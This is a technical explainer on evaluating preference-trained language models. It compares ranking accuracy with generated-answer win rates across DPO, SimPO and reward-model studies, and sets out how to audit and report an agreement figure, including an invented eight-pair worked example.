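A policy's agreement score can stay the same while its generated answers get much worse. Suppose a policy writes good answers, and someone alters it so that it outputs only the word "banana" 99% of the time and behaves as before the other 1%. The log-probability of every answer in the preference dataset falls by 4.6 nats (log 100), so the raw and reference-normalised margins don't change, and neither do the agreement scores based on them. But the altered policy now loses almost every comparison with the original.

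A policy can also improve without any change in agreement. It will almost never write either answer in the worked pair, so training could move probability from other bad answers to other good ones without changing the ratio between these two.

Researchers call answers sampled from the current policy on-policy, and answers from any other source off-policy. Chen and colleagues point out that training a strong classifier on the preference data could maximise ranking accuracy, but that such a model might not write good text. The implicit reward model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles without generating any is a real example. In ordinary preference training, the same weights determine both the margins and the answers, so the two usually change together, though not always in the same direction.

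### Agreement and win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for one pass through HH-RLHF and computed the ranking accuracy and the win rate at a series of checkpoints. For the win rate, they used the GPT-4 annotator from AlpacaEval to judge 500 responses to prompts from the training data. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

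Near the start, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Further from it, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was also still falling, so a developer watching only the loss and ranking accuracy would not have noticed the drop in win rate.

A second experiment varied the influence of the reference model. The modified loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (policy's raw margin − γ × reference's raw margin))

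Ordinary DPO has γ = 1. Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. In the worked pair, the reference prefers the wrong answer by 41 nats. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0, the pair starts with a loss of 4.1 and 98% of the maximum gradient weight, so training works strongly to correct the order. With γ = 2, the loss starts at 0.016 and the weight at 1.6%, as if the model had already learned the pair. For a pair that the reference ranks correctly by 41 nats, the starting values for γ = 0 and γ = 2 are swapped.

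The nine models showed the same pattern. Ranking accuracy and win rate increased together among models whose weights had stayed close to their starting values, and moved in opposite directions among those further away. The two measures also tracked each other better when γ was larger. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margin too far damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining, but their experiments don't isolate this cause.

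The evidence comes from one small model, one dialogue dataset and one automated judge, and the model was tested on prompts it had trained on. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ±4 points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring checkpoints. Distances between weights also aren't comparable across models, so the experiment doesn't give other developers a threshold they could use.

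In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with larger models. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using each of three methods: DPO, a hinge loss adapted from SLiC-HF, and IPO, which pushes the reference-normalised margin toward a fixed target. They tried six settings of each method and compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The runs with the widest gap between the log-probabilities of better and worse answers often didn't have the highest probability of winning these comparisons. With DPO and IPO in particular, very wide gaps after 1,000 steps came with a lower probability of winning.

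Shi and colleagues measured the average size of the gap per token, not the share of pairs with a positive gap, so their result supports Chen and colleagues' finding but does not replicate it. They judged answers with a reward model, which they trusted because it ranked first on RewardBench. Their result therefore depends on whether a reward model that is accurate on that benchmark also judges new answers well.

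The study also describes two warning signs that an evaluator can compute from the logits already needed for the margins. The first is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. As the preferred answer loses probability, this entropy first rises because the probabilities of the answer's tokens move closer to those of the alternatives. If the entropy then falls, probability is concentrating on other tokens. The second is a fall in the total probability of the most probable tokens, which makes sampled text more random.

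### Requiring a larger margin

SimPO lets the developer set a target for the difference in reward, which its loss subtracts from the actual difference before applying the sigmoid. The worked pair has a length-normalised margin of +0.10 nats per token, so with β = 2 the difference in reward is 0.2. Without a target, the pair has a gradient weight of 45%. With a target of 1, the weight is 69%, and it stays above 50% until the margin reaches 0.5 nats per token.

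Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with different target reward margins. As the target increased, reward accuracy on held-out pairs increased, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. For SimPO, reward accuracy is the same as length-normalised ranking accuracy, so this experiment directly compares an agreement score with the quality of generated answers.

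A moderate target was useful. Setting the target to zero lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model with only basic fine-tuning, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. But larger targets also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers, a form of likelihood displacement. Meng and colleagues suggest there is a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and leave it to future work.

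The SimPO paper also reports that SimPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, and it attributes SimPO's better answers to this more accurate ranking. But in the experiment with target margins, accuracy kept rising after the answers had started to get worse, so higher accuracy doesn't always lead to better answers. SimPO and DPO also differ in several other ways that could affect the answers.

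Moving further from the reference model can sometimes help. In the same Mistral setting, a smaller β increased the KL divergence from the reference but could improve the win rate. With an instruction-tuned Llama 3, a large β of 10 worked better. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not help, which would explain why the best distance depends on the starting model.

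### Using accuracy to choose a reward model

Developers also use agreement to choose an explicit reward model for training another model. This choice relies on a different link, between the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on its scores. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this link in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

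Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one, and a random answer from its ranking became the dispreferred one. DPO on the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labeled their training data. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on answers from these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

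Frick and colleagues compared the outcome with several measures of each reward model. Accuracy was the share of human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, on which the reward model chose correctly. They also had each reward model rank the 20 chat models that had written those answers, and correlated this ranking with the human one. The table combines results the same team published in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The middle columns cover only hard prompts.

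| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 chat models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
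| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 before this training, so four of the nine reward models brought no detectable improvement.

Accuracy on human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of the final score. Rank correlation, Spearman's or Kendall's, had almost no relationship with that score. This can happen because DPO learns from individual pairs. Skywork Gemma, for example, ranked the 20 chat models almost as people did but was the least accurate on individual pairs. Accuracy on answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, was also somewhat predictive, but less so than accuracy on human labels.

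Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome. The correlation reached 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its weakest prompt categories, perhaps because the policy can exploit any weakness during training. With nine policies, the 95% interval for 0.77 is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Searching many combinations of measures and prompt categories for the best predictor also tends to inflate the highest correlation. The relationship is loose enough that OffsetBias had one of the lowest accuracies but its policy came fourth.

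Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that did well on that benchmark, so the differences between them were small. A benchmark may separate bad reward models from good ones without ranking the best ones correctly. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method. None of the nine scorers was an implicit reward, so the results apply to log-probability margins only by analogy.

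### Later studies of accuracy and training results

The value of accuracy depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested two uses. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, a model's average accuracy on the benchmark had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the answers it picked.

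The link was much weaker for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that updates the policy using rewards for its own answers. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores gave some warning of poor PPO results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to results close to those of the DPO version.

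Some of the most accurate reward models gave much worse results because they came from a different base model than the policy. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

A perfectly accurate reward model can still work poorly for training. Suppose it ranks every answer correctly but gives the answers the policy usually writes rewards between 0.50 and 0.52, with rewards near 0 and 1 only for answers the policy hardly ever writes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on how much they differ between sampled answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow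 when the rewards for the policy's own answers have low variance.

Their main experiment also used Pythia-2.8B, with a strong reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from UltraFeedback, and constructed a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the policy's answers similar rewards. They also trained the policy directly on the true reward. The table shows three of these cases, with rewards on a common scale.

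| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Constructed to be perfectly accurate | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training with the constructed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. After one pass of training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues caution that the correlation with accuracy is negative partly because they included the constructed model, and that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship.

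A reward model's accuracy matters more in longer training. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off earlier and could start to fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's answers were especially prone to this. It is therefore safer to test a reward model on answers sampled from the policy it will train.

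### What to infer from a rise in agreement

A rise in reward accuracy on held-out pairs shows that what the policy learned from the training labels carries over to new pairs. While the policy is still close to its reference, a rise in reward accuracy or ranking accuracy is a reasonable sign that training is working, and a flat score is a reason to check the data and code before paying for judges. Developers can't use either score to decide when to stop training, because agreement kept rising as the answers got worse in experiments by both Chen and colleagues and Meng and colleagues.

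To choose a checkpoint, the developer has to sample answers. A practical test is to generate answers from several checkpoints on the same held-out prompts, using the sampling settings that users will get. A judge then sees each answer and the starting model's answer in random order and picks the better one. A win rate of 53% could easily be chance on 500 prompts, but on 2,000 the uncertainty shrinks to about ±2 points. The developer should also record answer lengths, repetition and refusals. If the judge is automated, people should judge a sample of the same comparisons to check it.

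If the model will serve as a scorer, the developer can label pairs of answers sampled from the policy it will score and measure agreement on those. Best-of-N sampling is also easy to test directly. The scorer picks one of 16 sampled answers, and a judge compares it with another of the 16 drawn at random. For reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to check how widely rewards vary among answers to the same prompt, then run a short training trial and judge the resulting answers.

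## Auditing a reported agreement figure

If a developer reports only that a model agrees with human preferences 75% of the time, readers can't tell which margin the developer used, which pairs, or how many. An auditor who has the token counts and log-probabilities can compute the score under every margin rule and find the one that gives 75%.

### Eight pairs scored by four margins

The table below shows an invented evaluation of eight pairs, starting with the pair worked through in earlier sections. For each answer, it lists the number of tokens, then the log-probability under the policy, then the log-probability under the reference model.

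| Pair | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Raw | Length-normalised | Reference-normalised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120, −132, −138 | 80, −96, −97 | −36 | +0.10 | +5 | +0.038 |
| 2 | 200, −240, −250 | 150, −165, −171 | −75 | −0.10 | +4 | +0.010 |
| 3 | 60, −54, −57 | 90, −99, −101 | +45 | +0.20 | +1 | +0.028 |
| 4 | 150, −150, −159 | 100, −120, −128 | −30 | +0.20 | +1 | −0.020 |
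| 5 | 40, −52, −51 | 160, −144, −150 | +92 | −0.40 | −7 | −0.063 |
| 6 | 180, −198, −209 | 60, −78, −80 | −120 | +0.20 | +9 | +0.028 |
| 7 | 100, −110, −112 | 100, −108, −113 | −2 | −0.02 | −3 | −0.030 |
| 8 | 90, −81, −86 | 140, −154, −157 | +73 | +0.20 | +2 | +0.034 |
| Score | | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 5/8 |

Only the reference-normalised margin gives 6/8, so the reported 75% is a reward accuracy. The policy's raw ranking accuracy is 3/8, or 37.5%. Subtracting the reference-normalised margin from the raw margin gives the reference model's margin, which is positive for pairs 3, 5, 7 and 8, so the reference model ranked 4/8 correctly. Training moved six pairs toward the label, but it corrected none of the four wrong rankings and reversed pair 7, which the reference model had ranked correctly by a margin of 1 nat.

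A rule that always prefers the longer answer scores 4.5/8, with half credit for pair 7, where the answers are equally long. The raw margin favors the shorter answer in all seven other pairs, so its score reflects almost nothing except length.

The reward accuracy reflects more than answer length. The reward favours the preferred answer in all four pairs where that answer is longer and in two of the three where it is shorter. Weighting the two groups equally gives 83%, compared with 50% for any rule based only on which answer is longer. But this advantage depends entirely on pairs 3 and 8. The result on pair 4 is also fragile, because its margin is only 1 nat and changes sign after length normalisation. If pair 4 were counted as wrong, the score would be 5/8.

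Eight pairs are far too few for any of these comparisons. The 95% Wilson interval for 6/8 runs from about 41% to 93%, so the result is compatible with guessing. With 100 pairs, the same 75% would give an interval of 66–82%. The evidence for a difference between the raw and reference-normalised scores is also weak. The two scores disagree on five pairs, and the reference-normalised margin is right on four of them, but five fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

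### From symptom to test

The table lists the most likely cause of each symptom and a test for it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Score well below 50% | Raw margins on pairs whose preferred answers are longer, reversed labels, or more than two answers per prompt | Score "prefer the shorter" on the same pairs, read ten labelled pairs, and work out the chance level |
| All margins zero | The policy and reference are the same checkpoint, or the code compares an answer with itself | Compare both models' log-probabilities for one answer, then print both answers of one pair |
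| Score vanishes on length-matched pairs | Length produced the agreement | Compare the drop with the sampling error of the smaller set, then test whether the margin improves on a prediction from length alone |
| Score collapses under paraphrase | The reward depends on particular tokens, or the paraphrases changed the meaning | Check the paraphrases, then score them with an explicit reward model trained on the same data |
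| Margin rises while both log-probabilities fall | Likelihood displacement | Score a fixed set of pairs at every checkpoint, then sample new answers to see what gained probability |

The eight pairs do not show the last symptom. Training made both the preferred and the dispreferred answers more probable on average, with mean log-ratios of policy to reference of +5.6 and +4.1 nats respectively.

If every margin is zero, the agreement figure depends on how ties are scored. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, gives ties no credit, so such a run would score 0%. A single zero is less alarming, because it can come from a pair of identical answers. Khorasani and colleagues found one such pair in the HelpSteer2 training data and another in HelpSteer3.

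A score below 50% can be above chance if the test has more than two answers per prompt. *RMGAP* also has a test with four answers per prompt, in which a model must rank the right one first. Its two DPO models succeeded 31% and 30% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance.

Length bias can raise or lower agreement, depending on the data. *LaSeR* (2025) plotted the cumulative implicit reward over the tokens of 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote to one competition mathematics problem. In all 32, the reward tended to rise with length. The paper notes that in reasoning tasks, incorrect solutions are usually longer than correct ones. A bias toward longer responses that raises agreement on chat data could therefore push agreement below 50% on mathematics.

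Zhou and Li built a control for such effects into their benchmark. Language models wrote four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts, and then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. Every answer is preferred under its own prompt and rejected under the other three, so a rule that ignores the prompt can score at most 50% on pairs, whichever features of the answers it uses. The DPO version of Tulu 3 8B scored 55.4%, and an explicit reward model built on the same underlying model scored 62.7%. Even if we count each set of four answers as a single result, the uncertainty is about ±3 points, so the DPO model made some use of the prompt.

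In a paraphrase test, accuracy can drop because some paraphrases changed the meaning of the answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers in 200 UltraFeedback test pairs, using as few of the original words as possible. The accuracy of implicit rewards fell from 64.6% to 57.9%. GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the 400 rewrites as ones that may have changed the meaning. Even if these belonged to nine different pairs and each turned a correct ranking into a wrong one, they would explain only 4.5 of the 6.7 percentage points lost.

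### What a report must state

Someone trying to reproduce an agreement figure needs the following information:

- the dataset, its revision and split, every filter, and the identity of any sampled pairs
- whether the policy trained on those pairs
- who or what made the labels, and what happened to pairs labelled as ties
- the exact checkpoints of the policy and the reference model
- the formula, including whether it sums or averages over tokens and any length penalty
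- the complete text that the models received, including the chat template and any system message
- which tokens count, including the end token, and how the code treats pairs that are too long
- the credit for a margin of zero
- the numbers of pairs and prompts, and how the score combines subsets
- an interval, with the source of variation it covers
- the score of "prefer the longer" on the same pairs
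- the version of the code and the numerical precision

Several of these details, including the treatment of ties, can change the result substantially. When Khorasani and colleagues removed tied labels, they lost 22% of their HelpSteer2 training comparisons but only 6% of those from HelpSteer3. If a policy scored 60% on HelpSteer2 without the ties, including them with half credit would lower the score to 57.8%, and including them with no credit would lower it to 46.8%.

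Readers can easily overlook the source of the labels when a paper reports agreement with a "ground truth". *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) ranks five answers by their log-probability per token and compares the result with a target ranking produced by a reward model. A high score therefore means that the policy agrees with the reward model, but not necessarily with people.

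Chat templates can also insert text that changes from day to day, such as the date, so two runs of the same code could give the model different prompts. Khorasani and colleagues avoided this in one part of their method by fixing the date in the Llama template at 26 July 2024. Their paper reports win rates, not an agreement score, but its appendix is a good example of what to disclose. It lists the dataset and model revisions, states that answer lengths include the end-of-turn token, and gives the length limit, which excluded 354 of 36,299 HelpSteer3 pairs from one stage of training.

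The method of averaging can move a score across the 50% chance level. The documentation in AI2's RewardBench repository includes example results for an explicit reward model that got 29.5% of the mathematics pairs right and averaged 63.8% on six sets of code pairs. The benchmark weights mathematics and code equally, so the model's Reasoning score is 46.7%. A plain average over the seven sets would be 58.9%.

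### Applying the list to a published figure

The 64.6% figure for implicit rewards on UltraFeedback is a suitable test case. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) names the version of the dataset and describes the filters. The researchers removed pairs with a prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens, counted with one Llama tokenizer, and prompts containing "translate" or "translation". They then drew 2,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs at random. The figure comes from the test pairs, which matters because average accuracy on the training pairs was above 99.3%.

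The scoring rule is also clear. It sums log-ratios to a reference, normally the model training started from, with β = 0.01 and half credit for ties. The 64.6% is an average over six named language models with three random seeds each.

The description of the experiment's data and training omits the chat template, the treatment of the end token, the dataset revision and the identity of the 200 test pairs. It also omits the origin of the labels, which is in the dataset's documentation. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the 64.6% doesn't measure agreement with people. An auditor would have to look for the other missing details in the code or ask the researchers.

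The list of test pairs is probably the most important omission. A model with an accuracy of 64.6% could get scores 9 points apart on two random draws of 200 pairs. An auditor who drew new pairs therefore couldn't tell whether a difference of a few points came from the sample or from a mistake in the template.

The paper reports 64.6% ± 0.6 points agreement, where the ±0.6 is the standard deviation over three random seeds. The uncertainty from having only 200 pairs is larger, about ±7 points for one model. Averaging over six models reduces this uncertainty only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different pairs.

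The comparison with explicit reward models is more secure. The reward models averaged 75.2% and scored higher in all 18 comparisons, one for each combination of language model and seed. These comparisons aren't independent, because they all used the same 200 pairs. But even if the two averages came from single models tested on separate samples, the margin of error on the 10.6-point gap would be about ±9 points, so the interval would still exclude zero.

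Readers could also mistake the paper's "absolute reward margin" for a measure of agreement. It averages the reward differences without their signs, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the eight invented pairs, the reference-normalised margins average +1.5 nats with their signs and 4 nats without them, because the incorrect pairs, 5 and 7, then count as if they were correct. In the paper's results on paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs, implicit reward models trained on chat had an absolute margin of 0.73 and an accuracy of 57.9%. Those trained on mathematics had almost the same margin, 0.70, but an accuracy of 43.3%.

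The result tables don't include a score for always preferring the longer answer. An auditor could calculate one with only the test pairs and a tokenizer, without running a language model.
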